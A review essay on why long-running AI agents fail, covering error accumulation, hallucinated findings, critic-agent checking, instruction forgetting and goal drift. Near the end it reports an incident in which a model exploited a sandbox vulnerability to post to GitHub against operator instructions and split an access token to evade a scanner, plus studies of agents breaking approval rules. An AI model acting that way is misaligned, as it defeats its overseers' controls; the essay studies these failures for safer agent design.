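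In *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, Mittal (2026) argues that agents fail because of the number of steps they take, not the length of their context. Mittal analysed 10,664 runs by nine models on four synthetic tasks. In three of the tasks, the model had to keep account balances, follow a variable through a series of assignments, or apply a series of edits to a short string. In the fourth, it followed a hidden chain of nodes by making its own tool calls.

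Mittal presented each of the first three tasks in three ways, with the same operations. The model received one instruction per turn with the full history, one instruction per turn with a shortened history and a record of the current state, or all the instructions in a single prompt. The slopes below show how much the logarithm of the odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) changed each time the number of operations doubled.

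| Presentation | Slope per doubling | Effect on the odds of success |
|---|---|---|
| One instruction per turn, full history | −0.44 | multiplied by 0.64 |
| One instruction per turn, shortened history | −0.69 | multiplied by 0.50 |
| All instructions in one prompt | −0.40 | multiplied by 0.67 |

The first and third slopes are statistically indistinguishable, so spreading the work over many turns does not seem to make success fall faster. As tasks grew, the models did worst with the shortened history. Mittal concludes that the decline comes from carrying out many dependent steps, and warns that cutting the context to save money is likely to backfire.

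The evidence does not support such a general conclusion. Shortening the history removes information, so if the record of the current state is wrong or incomplete, the model can no longer check it against the earlier turns. A shorter history helped in the running-sum experiment because it kept everything the model needed, so the effect depends on what the harness carries over. The tasks in this comparison also had at most 32 operations, and even their full histories were probably short, so the results are weak evidence about contexts of 100,000 tokens. A high step count does not always lower accuracy either, as the undisturbed runs in Serval's record-numbering experiment showed.

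Another limitation is that most of the models were small or already old in 2026. The three proprietary ones were GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Claude 3 Haiku. On the chain of tool calls, seven of the nine models always succeeded at two steps, but none succeeded more than a third of the time at sixteen. Current models may also fail much more often beyond some number of steps, but these results do not show what that number is.

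Mittal reports that the formula pⁿ fitted the results better than two alternatives in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task, but it can still predict badly. Qwen2.5-72B completed 87% of the eight-step chains, which implies a step accuracy of 98.3%. At sixteen steps, the formula therefore predicts a success rate of 76%, but the measured rate was 13%. The published percentages are consistent with only 15 runs per setting, so they are imprecise, but the gap between the predicted and measured rates is very large.

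In the longer runs, average step accuracy fell from 58% in the first third to 44% in the last. Self-conditioning would produce this drop, but the scoring may be a simpler explanation. The paper does not explain how it scored steps that follow an error. If a model correctly adds a payment to a balance that is already wrong, and the step counts as an error, accuracy will fall even if the model makes no new mistakes.

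Mittal gives a mean step reliability of 0.61 and projects a 42% success rate for tasks of eight steps and 24% for tasks of a hundred. But if every step had a reliability of 0.61, the success rate would be about 2% at eight steps and practically zero at a hundred. Mittal most likely projected success for each combination of model and task and then averaged the results, though the paper does not say so. For example, if half the combinations had a reliability of 0.99 and half had 0.23, the mean would be 0.61, and average success would be 46% at eight steps and 18% at a hundred, which is close to the published figures.

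If this is right, the 42% comes from mixing combinations that nearly always succeed with others that nearly always fail. It would be a poor guide to any particular agent, just as a mix of easy and hard tasks can hide an agent's true error rate. The problem with the projections is a good reason to follow Mittal's recommendation that companies measure step reliability on their own tasks.

### What kinds of error end a run

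The simple model treats all errors alike. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) examines which kinds occur as tasks get longer. Its benchmark, HORIZON, lengthens tasks by inserting necessary steps or joining several tasks. It covers websites, operating systems, databases and simulated robots.

Of 3,132 runs, 1,995 failed, and a language model sorted the failures into seven types. An agent could misread or miss a change in its environment, misunderstand the instruction, make a false assumption, plan badly, overlook a constraint that was still in its context, lose information that had dropped out of its context, or let an earlier error accumulate. On a sample of 40 runs, the model's labels agreed well with a human expert's.

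| Domain | Runs that succeeded | Failures due to planning | Other common causes of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Websites | 24.1% | 74.9% | environment (11.3%), lost information (6.2%) |
| Operating systems | 40.3% | 36.7% | instruction (25.9%), environment (17.3%), lost information (15.1%) |
| Databases | 36.9% | 79.3% | false assumptions (7.5%) |
| Simulated robots | 42.2% | 94.9% | none above 6% |

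Accumulated errors made up only 0.1% of failures in operating systems and did not appear in the other domains. This is far below the estimates of 20% to 48% from the three agent benchmarks, but the difference may come mostly from how failures were labeled. In their worked examples, Wang and colleagues chose the most immediate cause at the point where the run went wrong, so a bad plan at step 3 that leads to fifty useless steps would count as a planning error. They also note that planning errors often arise early and spread through later actions. The small share of accumulated errors therefore does not show that early mistakes did little damage.

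It can be hard to assign a single cause to a failed run. In one example, the agent had found the total of a customer's latest cancelled order, $365.42, but wrote that it would report the figure after visiting the Video Games section of the shop. It had already left the orders page for that section more than once. It went there again without reporting the total, and the run ended at its 60-step limit. Wang and colleagues classify this as an accumulated error, but it could also count as bad planning.

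As the robot tasks got longer, the success rate fell much faster than the simple model would predict. GPT-5-mini succeeded in 92.6% of the shortest tasks and 40.7% of those at the next level. If that level had only added a second, independent task of equal difficulty, the success rate would have been about 86%. The agent had to write its whole plan before the robot moved, so it could not see a failed grasp and try again. This helps explain both the steep drop and the very high share of planning errors.

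The study's text lists the models as GPT-5-mini and Claude 4 Sonnet, but a chart with the same success rates labels them GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so comparisons between models need some care.

### Recovering from errors

Agents that see the result of each action can correct some of their mistakes, and this extends a run more than the simple model allows. Suppose an agent repairs a fraction c of its errors before they do any harm. The share of steps that leave a lasting error is then (1 − p)(1 − c), and the 50% length becomes roughly

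n = 0.693 / ((1 − p)(1 − c))

With 99% accuracy per step and no corrections, the agent gets through 69 steps. If it repairs nine errors out of ten, it gets through about 693, the same as an agent that makes a tenth as many errors and never corrects any. The repairs take extra steps, so the real gain is somewhat smaller.

Some agents almost certainly benefit from correcting their errors. In the experiments by Sun and colleagues, the software agent with the smaller context repaired 58% of the faults in an average of 96.5 calls. Without any corrections, it would have needed about 99.4% accuracy on every call to do this. It more likely made more errors than that and fixed some of them, since an agent that repairs software can run the program to check the repair.

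Newer models also seem better at correcting themselves. For *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, METR's staff read 31 failed runs by an early version of GPT-4 and 32 runs by a later model. The later model was much more likely to adapt after a mistake, whereas the older one tended to repeat the action that had failed. Agents still had trouble when the environment gave no clear feedback or when they had to look for relevant information themselves.

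Agents still repeat failed actions. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026), a review of 27 papers, describes software agents that reread files and repeated failed tool calls more often as their conversations grew. The extra text left less room in the context for useful information.

Noticing an error is not always enough to recover from it. Cheng and colleagues looked only at responses in which a model had correctly judged the earlier solution to be wrong. In these responses, the two OpenReasoning-Nemotron models were at least about as accurate as they were without the earlier solution, but GPT-OSS-20B was still far less accurate. When GPT-OSS-20B repeatedly revised its own answers, its accuracy fell from one round to the next. Taking the most common answer from several independent attempts improved its accuracy.

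Asking models to check their work more has mixed results too. Sinha and colleagues told models to check their previous total on every turn. Gemma3 models became more accurate at first, but the checks used up their context, and accuracy later collapsed. The Qwen3 thinking models hardly improved, partly because they made arithmetic mistakes while checking.

A check is more reliable when it brings in evidence from outside the model. If the agent investigating the security alert names a parent program that does not exist on the machine, its next query returns nothing, which gives it a reason to reread the log. But if it misreads the times and concludes that irregular commands run every fifteen minutes, it may never make a query that contradicts this. It could then close the alert as routine monitoring while an intruder is still on the machine.

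## How false findings enter an investigation, and how they are caught

An agent that closes a security alert as routine monitoring will give a reason, such as that the same commands run every fifteen minutes. If that reason is false, the agent may have misread the times in the log, or it may never have retrieved the log. The stated reason alone doesn't show which error occurred, and a reviewer has to look in a different place for each.

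| Fault | Example from the alert | How a reviewer can find it |
|---|---|---|
| Invented observation | The report quotes a log entry that no query returned | Search the tool results for the entry |
| Misread evidence | The commands ran at irregular times, but the agent reports a regular schedule | Reread the result that the agent relied on |
| Action never taken | The report says the agent checked the login records, but it never queried them | Search the list of tool calls |
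| Overstated conclusion | The agent finds no logins with the password on one server and reports that nobody has used it | Compare what the query covered with what the report claims |

Ordinary software can check whether a log entry or tool call exists, provided the harness has kept the complete record. Catching misreadings and overstatements takes judgement, because every name and number in the finding may appear in the evidence.

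Agents often overstate what they know when the evidence does not settle a question. *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?* (Zhan, Fan and colleagues, 2026) tested six deep-research agents, which search the web and write reports, on 25 solvable questions made unanswerable by changing a condition, such as a date. Each agent had two attempts per question and got credit if either was right. Google's Gemini agent recognised none of the 25 as unanswerable, and OpenAI's recognised 7. An open-source agent from Salesforce recognised 20, but it also failed all 25 answerable questions in the same test, so it was probably giving up on most questions rather than weighing the evidence.

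A finding can also be false even when the log entry is real and the agent has read it correctly. Albayaydh and colleagues describe a study in which models missing a detail required for a tool call tended to make up a plausible value instead of asking for it. If the alert didn't name the machine and the agent guessed, its query could return genuine records from the wrong machine. The citation would look sound to a reviewer who checked only the result and not the query.

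### From an empty result to a conclusion

*Beyond Final Answers* (Badave, Borse and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a simulated industrial site. The agents had to find out whether the water flow in a cooling machine had been abnormal during a particular week. One agent downloaded the sensor data and confirmed that it included the flow readings. A second agent ran an anomaly detection tool, which returned nothing. The agent that wrote the final answer then reported anomalies.

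That run ended with the false finding, but a longer investigation would have continued from it. Suppose the agent in the password case searches for every login that used the exposed password, and the search fails and returns an empty result. The agent writes that there have been no such logins in thirty days. It then decides not to check which other servers accept the password, because nobody seems to have used it.

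Fifteen steps later, the agent finds that someone logged in to a backup server at 3 a.m. from an unfamiliar address. It has already ruled out misuse of the password, so it attributes the login to maintenance. The final report rates the exposure as low risk and gives two reasons: there were no logins with the password, and the activity on the backup server was routine.

The second reason depends on the first, although it looks like independent support. The false finding also kept the agent from running the queries most likely to refute it. A reader who starts from the report has to go back to the failed search to discover that the agent has no evidence about logins.

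*AgentHallu* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports a case in which an agent misidentified three regions labelled X, Y and Z at its first step. It then passed the wrong regions to a Python program and gave a wrong answer. Checking the program for bugs would not have revealed the mistake, because it was in the program's input.

### Snowballing

*How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (Zhang, Press and colleagues, 2023) introduced the term hallucination snowballing for a model that commits to an early mistake and then makes further false claims it would not otherwise make. The researchers wrote three sets of questions on which ChatGPT and GPT-4 often gave a wrong answer and then justified it with at least one more false claim. When shown their own false claims separately, ChatGPT recognised 67% as mistakes and GPT-4 recognised 87%, so the models often had the knowledge to avoid them.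 Snowballing resembles self-conditioning, but in snowballing the later error helps to justify the earlier one.

Not every false statement has this effect. In *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write biographies. They made the first sentence false, for example by changing Harrison Ford's date of birth, and let the model continue. In the next sentence, 91.5% of the facts were correct, compared with 92.0% when the opening was unchanged. Across all the text after the first sentence, accuracy was slightly higher with the false opening (91.2%) than with the unchanged one (90.8%).

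The two results are compatible because little in a biography depends on the exact date of birth, whereas Zhang and colleagues' models were producing justifications for the answer itself. Similarly, in an investigation, a mistake about a machine's software version may do little harm, but a mistake about who ran the suspicious commands affects almost everything that follows.

*Reliability Scales Inversely* (Chakrabarti, 2026) measured how often one unsupported claim follows another within a single response. In an 8-billion-parameter model, about 29% of claims that followed a supported claim were unsupported, compared with roughly half of those that followed an unsupported claim, a ratio of 1.71. In a 0.6-billion-parameter model, the ratio was only 1.08, partly because most of its claims were unsupported anyway.

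A hard topic could produce the same pattern without one error causing the next. Chakrabarti reduced this problem by looking only at responses that contained both supported and unsupported claims, but a response can still move from familiar facts to obscure ones halfway through. Chakrabarti also used a stronger model to adjust the choice of tokens between an unsupported claim and the claim after it, which prevented 21% to 60% of the second false claims. This result is better evidence that one error leads to the next, though guidance from a stronger model might reduce errors wherever it is applied.

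The later errors were also harder to detect. One way to look for hallucinations is to sample several answers and measure how much their meanings differ, which is called semantic entropy. Chakrabarti found that semantic entropy was 28% to 34% lower for false claims that followed another false claim than for the first false claim in a series. If the same happens in agents, a supervisor who asks an agent to repeat a late finding may get the same false answer each time.

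### Hallucinations in whole runs

These studies examined single responses, but more recent ones cover complete agent runs. Badave and colleagues collected 225 runs by six model configurations on 42 industrial maintenance tasks. Human reviewers found a hallucination in 153 of the 224 runs with complete labels, or 68.3%. The rate ranged from 52.4% for the best configuration to 81.0% for the worst, and nearly half of the affected runs had more than one type of hallucination.

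The study's definition of hallucination is broad. The largest category (38.5% of cases) covers both agents that skipped a required step and agents that claimed to have completed one. Another includes correct statements on subjects outside an agent's role. The share of runs with a false finding is therefore probably lower than 68.3%, but the study does not report it separately.

Zhan and colleagues counted individual claims instead of runs, using software to compare each claim in a deep-research agent's work with the sources the agent had retrieved. Depending on the agent, 10% to 15% of claims had no support in any of those sources. For another 7% to 21%, the agent cited a source that did not support the claim, although another retrieved source did. A reader who follows such a citation may wrongly conclude that the agent made the claim up.

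These rates come from questions that Zhan and colleagues chose because agents tend to hallucinate on them. Of the 100 questions, 75 had produced the most hallucinations in two other research agents, and the other 25 were the unanswerable ones. The checking software was 95.2% accurate on one standard set of claims and 87.3% on a set of scientific claims, so some claims it counted as unsupported may have been sound.

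In the five agents whose plans were visible, 0.2% to 1.8% of actions built on an earlier hallucination. This rate is low, but one such action can ruin an investigation, for example when the agent decides not to check the other servers. The rate also leaves out actions the agent should have taken but didn't.

The AgentHallu benchmark contains 693 runs, averaging 7.6 steps each, and 443 of the runs include a hallucination. This proportion is a poor estimate of how often agents hallucinate, because Liu and colleagues kept only difficult cases by removing runs on which four model judges agreed. They also counted a run as hallucinated if its final answer was wrong, so a run in which the agent invented a finding but still reached the right answer would not count. The benchmark is more useful for testing whether a model can find the step that went wrong.

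### Does the rate rise, or do false claims accumulate?

False findings can add up over a long run even if the agent never becomes less reliable. To show that it does become less reliable, researchers have to compare the number of false findings per step or claim at each stage and check that the later work isn't simply harder.

Badave and colleagues report that the number of hallucinations per task, in the order tasks occur within a run, rises from 36 in the first task to 63 in the third and falls to 9 in the eighth. They suggest that the risk grows as text accumulates, then shrinks as the remaining work narrows. But they do not say how many runs reached each task. If only 20 runs had an eighth task, 9 hallucinations would be a rate of 45%, far higher than in the first task.

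Zhan and colleagues found that, in the Gemini and OpenAI agents, more than 57% of the errors that later errors depended on came in the first third of a run. An early error has more steps after it that can build on it, so early errors would dominate this count even if the error rate never changed. The result therefore doesn't show that the agents made more errors early on.

The studies of single responses measure the share of claims that are false, so they can distinguish a rising error rate from errors that accumulate only because the text is longer. Zhao and colleagues found that 5.5% of the facts were wrong in GPT-4o's biographies of about 100 words, and 9.5% in those of about 500 words. Longer preceding text did not make newly written biographies less accurate. Accuracy dropped more when the model kept writing about one subject than when it moved between several, so Zhao and colleagues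 concluded that the model was running out of facts it knew well.

Chakrabarti also found that the rate of unsupported claims rises over the course of a response. On one set of factual prompts, a 32-billion-parameter model's rate rose from 11% at the start to about 28% at the end. Chakrabarti argues that larger models are less reliable because their rate rises by a larger proportion. However, the smallest model's rate rose from 63% to about 72%, so the larger model still had a far lower rate at the end. A rate that starts at 63% also has little room to grow proportionally.

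Neither result applies directly to agents. GPT-4o was writing from memory and could run out of familiar facts, while an agent can search for new ones. In the running-sum experiment by Sinha and colleagues, the error rate did rise over many equally hard turns, but the errors were in arithmetic and lookup. The three agent benchmarks don't show whether agents become more likely to report false findings as an investigation goes on.

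### Checking one step at a time

People take a long time to find such errors by reading. Badave and colleagues' reviewers spent 8 to 12 minutes on each run. The security company Outtake began by reviewing every run of its investigation agent by hand, but found that this did not scale when transcripts covered 30 minutes of work. According to Anthropic's customer story *How Outtake built a cyber investigator on Claude*, a company can instead have another agent read the transcript and score the run.

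A model judge can be good at detecting that something is wrong but poor at identifying what. The judge that Badave and colleagues tested missed only 12 of the 153 runs in which people found a hallucination, but it flagged 36 of the 71 runs in which people found none. It did worst at catching an agent's references to things that did not exist, such as an earlier result, and missed 14 of 17.

In AgentHallu, models had to name the first step whose correction would have led to the right answer. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, with 41.1% accuracy. GPT-5 was right in 40.3% of runs with up to five steps and in 23.9% of runs with eleven or more. Longer runs have more steps to choose from, which explains part of the drop. The task is also hard for people. Annotators initially agreed on the step only 77.9% of the time, even with worked solutions to guide them.

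Models did better when they read the run one step at a time and checked each step for hallucinations before moving on. GPT-5's accuracy rose from 32.7% to 42.7%, but it used 25,454 tokens per run instead of 7,426. Checking small pieces of work seems worth the extra tokens when the reviewer needs to know where an error began. Slack designed its investigation service around a similar idea.

### Slack's Director, Experts and Critic

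The first version of Slack's service was little more than a 300-word prompt. Some of its investigations were excellent, but in others it jumped to a convenient conclusion. Telling the model to question its evidence helped only somewhat, so Slack's engineers split the work among several agents and made checking a separate task.

In Slack's system, a Director decides what to ask and when to stop. Four Experts search for evidence, one each for access, cloud infrastructure, source code and known threats, and a Critic reviews what they find. The Director puts its question to all four Experts in the discovery phase and chooses one in the trace phase. The Experts process the most data, so Slack runs them on a cheap model. It runs the Critic on a more expensive model and the Director on the most expensive.

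In the system that Slack's *Managing context in long-run agentic applications* describes, Experts must cite the tool calls that support their findings. The Critic receives a summary of the findings and has four tools for checking them. These let it see what an Expert asked for in a tool call, read the result, see which tools a particular Expert had, and list the whole team's tools. The Critic can therefore notice when a result doesn't support a finding, a query was badly written, or the Director put a question to the wrong Expert.

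In the case of the exposed password, an Expert had looked at the evidence and judged that the monitoring job handled its credentials securely. The Critic reviewed that work, saw the password and reported the contradiction, and the Director redirected the investigation. A search for invented log entries would not have caught the mistake, because the evidence was genuine and the Expert had misread it.

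Three documents carry information from one round to the next:

- The Journal is the Director's working record. Its entries can be decisions, observations, findings, questions, actions or hypotheses, and every agent receives the whole Journal in its prompt.
- The Review is the Critic's report on the Experts' findings, with a credibility score for each.
- The Timeline is the Critic's account of what happened and when. The Critic builds it from the latest Review, the previous Timeline and the Journal, leaves out events without credible citations, and lists up to three important gaps.

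The harness passes no message history between calls to the agents. Slack says a long history costs more, slows the agents down, makes their answers worse and could make them less responsive to new information. Omitting the history also keeps an Expert's discarded guesses out of later prompts, unless one of the three documents repeats them.

Slack published extracts from an investigation into an alert that someone had loaded a kernel module, which is code that runs in the core of an operating system. In fact, a developer had only installed a software package, and the name of a script had triggered the detection rule. One analyst agent searched for the parent process under the wrong field name and found nothing. The Critic recorded this as a gap and gave the Timeline a score of 0.83. Without that check, another agent could have taken the empty result as evidence that the parent process didn't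 exist.

### What the scores for 170,000 findings show

The Critic scores each finding between 0 and 1. Slack gives the distribution for 170,000 findings:

| Score | Label | Criterion | Share of findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9–1.0 | Trustworthy | Several sources agree and nothing contradicts them | 37.7% |
| 0.7–0.89 | Highly plausible | One source corroborates the finding | 25.4% |
| 0.5–0.69 | Plausible | The evidence is mixed | 11.1% |
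| 0.3–0.49 | Speculative | The evidence is poor | 10.4% |
| 0.0–0.29 | Misguided | There is no evidence, or the Expert misinterpreted it | 15.4% |

The bottom two rows add up to 25.8%, or about 44,000 findings below the "plausible" threshold. The Critic regularly rejects the Experts' work, but we can't tell from the table how often the Experts hallucinate. The Critic is itself a model, and Slack does not report how often people agree with its scores. The lowest category also combines findings that misread the evidence with findings that have none.

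The true share of unsupported findings could be much higher or lower than 25.8%. If the Critic misses half of the unsupported findings and wrongly marks down 5% of the sound ones, about 46% of all findings would be unsupported. If it misses only a tenth but wrongly marks down 20% of the sound ones, the share would be about 8%. Slack could narrow this range by having people label a random sample of findings, including those with high scores.

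Slack also does not break down its figures by run length or round, so readers cannot tell whether Experts make more unsupported claims late in an investigation, or whether the Critic gets worse at catching them.

### Why a coherent account can be false

Slack accepts that a review by another model could give false assurance. It responds that the Critic uses a stronger model than the Experts, judges only the findings they submit, and must then fit the credible ones into a consistent Timeline.

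The first two replies are reasonable. A stronger model should make fewer misreadings like the one in the password case, and AgentHallu suggests that models check better when they have less to consider at once, but the best model in that benchmark still failed to locate most of the errors. Slack's Critic has an easier task because the Experts tell it which evidence to open, but it may still miss a mistake that a citation does not reveal.

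Slack's third reply is that a hallucination can survive only if it fits the evidence better than any competing real observation. This reply is weaker, because there may be no competing observation. In the hypothetical password case, no agent ran a working search of the logins, so nothing contradicts the statement that there were none. Even the night-time login to the backup server does not contradict it once the agent has explained that login as maintenance. If a single correct finding later conflicted with this account, the Critic might reject that finding for not fitting.

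The Critic also builds the Timeline from the text in its prompt, without reopening the evidence. If it wrongly accepts a finding in the first round, that event can pass from one Timeline to the next, and the Critic can then judge new findings against it. The Journal has a similar weakness. Slack describes its "finding" entries as confirmed facts, but the journaling tool only stores what the Director writes.

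Agreement between the Experts may be only weak evidence for a finding, because they all read the same Journal. In the kernel-module case, the Director recorded a preliminary verdict of "false positive" at 09:35:15 and then prepared another question for an Expert. At 09:40:47 it noted that all four Experts agreed with the verdict. The verdict was correct, but any Expert the Director questioned in between would already have seen it. If four Experts were each wrong 10% of the time and their errors were independent, all four would be wrong once in 10,000 cases. If the Journal contained a false premise in 5% of cases and all four accepted it, they would all be wrong about 500 times as often.

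Slack says that sharing too much information encourages confirmation bias, and its agents do not receive each other's full histories. It could go further by occasionally giving an Expert a question without the Journal. In the password case, an Expert that had not read that the password was unused would be more likely to search the logins again. The Critic could also prompt a new search by listing the missing login data as a gap, but only if it opened the original result and recognised that the search had failed.

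## How agents lose their goals and instructions over a long run

An agent can break its instructions even when all its findings are correct. Suppose the engineer who assigns the security alert allows the agent to read logs from any machine, but to log in only to the one that raised the alert. At step 150, the agent logs in to the backup server. This forbidden login could have at least three causes, and it would look the same in the record for each.

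The agent may have forgotten the limit in one of two ways. The harness may have dropped it when shortening the context. *The Horizon Gap* (2026) points out that a summary that keeps only what the task needs may leave out a rule that hasn't come up again. Or the limit may still be in the context without affecting what the model writes. In either case, the reasoning at step 150 would discuss the backup server without mentioning a limit, and repeating the limit would probably stop the agent.

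The agent may instead have given the limit less weight than newer text. Suppose that at step 148 it read a maintenance page with instructions for investigators to log in to the backup server and run a script. It could follow them even if it could still quote the limit. The engineer would then have to make clear whose instructions come first.

The agent's goal may also have drifted from investigating the alert to auditing the company's passwords. In that case, it logs in to the backup server because the audit requires it, and if the engineer asks about its goal, it describes the audit. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) explains that each action along the way can look reasonable on its own.

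### Instructions that are still in the context

*A GHOST in Long-Horizon Agents* (Shen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents obey a safety rule given earlier in a conversation. In the main example, a user asks an agent to clean up an inbox but to get approval before deleting anything. The conversation moves on to other subjects, and later the user asks the agent to resume the cleanup. Software checks whether the agent finished the job and whether it broke the rule.

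The researchers wrote 103 scenarios and ran each with a short or long conversation in between, with or without repeating the rule at the end. The table shows how often GPT-5.5 finished the job but broke the rule.

| Conversation in between | Rule repeated | Rule not repeated |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| Long | 1.0% | 12.4% |

GPT-5.5 did worse only when the conversation was long and nobody repeated the rule. Four other large models broke the rule in 8.9% to 9.7% of runs under those conditions. The long conversations were only about 6,000 tokens, so a full context window cannot explain the failures.

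The most obvious explanation is that the agent forgot the rule, but it may also have assumed that the rule no longer applied. Shen and colleagues treat a rule as valid until the user withdraws it, but an agent might reasonably wonder whether a condition on one request still applies many turns later. Asking the agent to list the rules it thinks still apply before it acts would help distinguish forgetting from this assumption.

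The risk of breaking a rule can add up over repeated opportunities, like the risk of error over many steps. If the risk were 12.4% each time, ten opportunities would give a 73% chance of at least one violation. But 12.4% is an average across scenarios. If the agent always broke the rule in an eighth of them and never in the rest, repeating the same scenario would not raise the risk.

Reminders work best when they are specific. The small model Qwen3.5-4B broke the rule in 31.1% of long runs when the rule was not repeated. A simple reminder in the prompt reduced this only to 28.0%, but a system that stored each rule and restored the relevant one alongside the new request reduced it to 4.3%. When Shen and colleagues also checked each action before it ran, GPT-5.5 broke no rules, and the share of jobs it completed safely rose from 76.3% to 94.0%.

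Constantly repeating instructions can do harm. In Serval's record-numbering experiment, the model also had to flag duplicate records. When the harness repeated all the rules before every record, the model made flagging mistakes within 25 steps in all eight runs. In a separate test, stating the correct count before each record fixed a wrong count within two steps.

The newest models still have trouble following long sets of instructions. Surge AI's *DAYJOB* reports a best score of 52.3%, by Claude Opus 5.5, on HANDBOOK.md, its own benchmark of whether agents follow company policies during long tasks. The score does not show how much of the difficulty comes from length.

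### The post to GitHub

An incident at OpenAI shows how hard it is to assign a cause after the fact. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes an internal model built to work on its own for very long periods. In one evaluation, the model worked on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI had instructed it to post its results only to Slack, but the contest's instructions were to submit them to a public GitHub repository.

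The model followed the contest's instructions. Its sandbox was supposed to block outside access, but the model spent an hour finding a vulnerability that let it make the submission. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other contestants had already seen the method and used it in their entries.

The model's persistence explains how the results reached GitHub, but not why it chose GitHub over Slack. OpenAI says earlier models gave up on the submission because they couldn't find a way out of the sandbox, so they had apparently made the same choice despite being less persistent.

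The account does not show that the model forgot the Slack instruction either. OpenAI does not say whether the instruction was still in the context or whether the model mentioned it in its reasoning. OpenAI says that its models were worse at remembering instructions in long runs and that training them to remember kept the new model aligned for longer, but it gives no figures and does not link this weakness to the GitHub post. The model may instead have given priority to the contest's instructions.

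Forgetting is even less likely to explain a second incident. The same model was trying to recover other systems' private solutions to a problem when a scanner detected an access token and blocked the attempt. The model split the token into two disguised pieces and rejoined them while its program was running. It wrote in its reasoning and to the user that it was doing this to get around the scanner.

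### Goal drift in a trading simulation

*Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (Arike, Donoway and colleagues, 2025) describes the most detailed early experiment on goal drift. An agent manages a share portfolio for a fictional firm in steps of one trading quarter. Its instructions are either to maximise profits or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it invests in. The two goals call for different shares, so the experimenters can tell from its purchases which goal it is pursuing.

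In one version, the agent receives news reports and emails that favour the other goal, such as a message from a pension fund that needs higher returns, but none directly tells it to change its goal. In another version, the agent has to pursue profit for a while to fund its main goal of cutting emissions, then notice when it has enough money and switch back.

The experimenters measured drift in two ways, each compared with an undisturbed run:

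drift through action = b − e

drift through inaction = w − v

Here b is the fraction of the available budget that the agent invests in line with its goal when undisturbed, and e is the fraction in the test. If the agent invests 80% in suitable stocks when undisturbed and 60% under pressure, it scores 0.2. w is the fraction of the portfolio still in the wrong companies at the end of the test, and v is the corresponding fraction in the undisturbed run. Negative results count as zero.

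| Model | Drift through action under pressure (profit goal, plain prompt) | Drift after temporarily pursuing profit |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | above 0.9 | none through action, slight through inaction |
| GPT-4o | above 0.9 | substantial |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.5–0.6 | near zero through action, growing through inaction |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.5–0.6 | substantial after 16 steps |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet was among the worst models in one test and the best in the other, probably because the instructions were worded differently. The plain prompt only stated the goal, while the prompt in the switching test told the agent that this was its one and only goal. A similarly explicit prompt also greatly reduced drift under pressure. Some of the drift with the plain prompt may therefore have been a sensible reading of an unclear instruction, since an employer who asks for profit doesn't necessarily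 want the agent to ignore complaints about pollution.

In the switching test, longer periods of pursuing profit led to more drift. Even after 64 steps, or more than 90,000 tokens, Sonnet bought the right shares, but it did not always sell all the old ones. The other models also tended to drift more through inaction than action. The equivalent in an investigation would be an agent that returns to the original alert when told to but leaves its password searches running.

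Arike and colleagues then tested whether distance from the instructions was enough to cause the drift by replacing the profit phase with a message of the same length that repeated a single token. Most drift scores were much lower than before. They also tested pattern-matching, the tendency to continue whatever behaviour the context contains, by replacing the agent's earlier messages and tool calls with random strings. The agent's drift score rose with the number of random strings in the context.

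They call this only suggestive evidence, because most of the correlations between the random-string test and the original drift scores were not statistically significant. The random-string test is also hard to interpret, because an agent that copies random strings can't use its tools and so gets the maximum drift score without adopting another goal. Liu's retrieval experiments suggest that a single repeated token is unusually easy to ignore, so the other test may understate the effect of distance when the text in between is ordinary.

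### Drift passed from one agent to another

Newer models resist this kind of pressure much better. *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) used the trading simulation with a more explicit prompt and models such as GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Over 30 steps, these newer models kept to the profit goal almost perfectly, and only the older GPT-4o mini drifted.

The researchers then let GPT-4o mini drift for 30 steps before having each model take over. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash generally continued in the wrong direction. The thinking versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually identified the correct goal but often failed to carry it out. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently kept to the correct goal.

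This is stronger evidence for pattern-matching than the random strings, because the context contained real decisions that served the wrong goal. It also resembles how models repeat earlier errors, although here the errors came from another model. All the models inherited the same GPT-4o mini run, so other histories might influence them more or less.

This result matters for teams of agents in which a cheap model starts an investigation and a stronger one takes over, because the stronger model may continue a line of work it would never have started. The effect varies by task, though. Menon and colleagues also simulated an emergency department in which the agent had to put insured patients ahead of uninsured ones, despite pressure to treat the sickest first. When newer models took over from GPT-4o mini under this pressure, all except Qwen3-235B largely returned to the assigned rule.

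Another of their tests distinguishes goal drift from a tendency to favor newer text. They put one goal in the system prompt, which holds the operator's standing instructions, and the opposite goal in a user message immediately after it. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini followed the system prompt in every run. The Gemini models and the standard Claude Sonnet 4.5 mostly followed the user, although they had resisted the pressure in the trading simulation. Qwen3-235B did well on this test but readily took on GPT-4o mini's drift. An agent can therefore be good at prioritizing the system prompt or at resisting drift without being good at both.

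Unclear wording again caused some of the apparent drift. GPT-5-mini performed perfectly only when the prompt specified that the budget included shares the agent already held.

### A year of running a vending machine

An agent can also lose track of its goal without the pressure to change course that the trading agents faced. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) gave agents a simulated vending machine to run. Each agent started with $500, paid a $2 daily fee, and had to order stock by email, fill the machine and set prices. Most runs used about 25 million tokens. The model saw only the most recent 30,000 at a time, but it could save notes elsewhere.

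Claude 3.5 Sonnet finished with an average of $2,218 in cash and stock, compared with $844 for the one person who tried the task. But every model had runs that failed. Typically, an agent assumed that an order had arrived because its delivery date had come, tried to stock the machine too early in the day, and got an error. It could have waited a few hours, but instead it started working on a problem that didn't exist.

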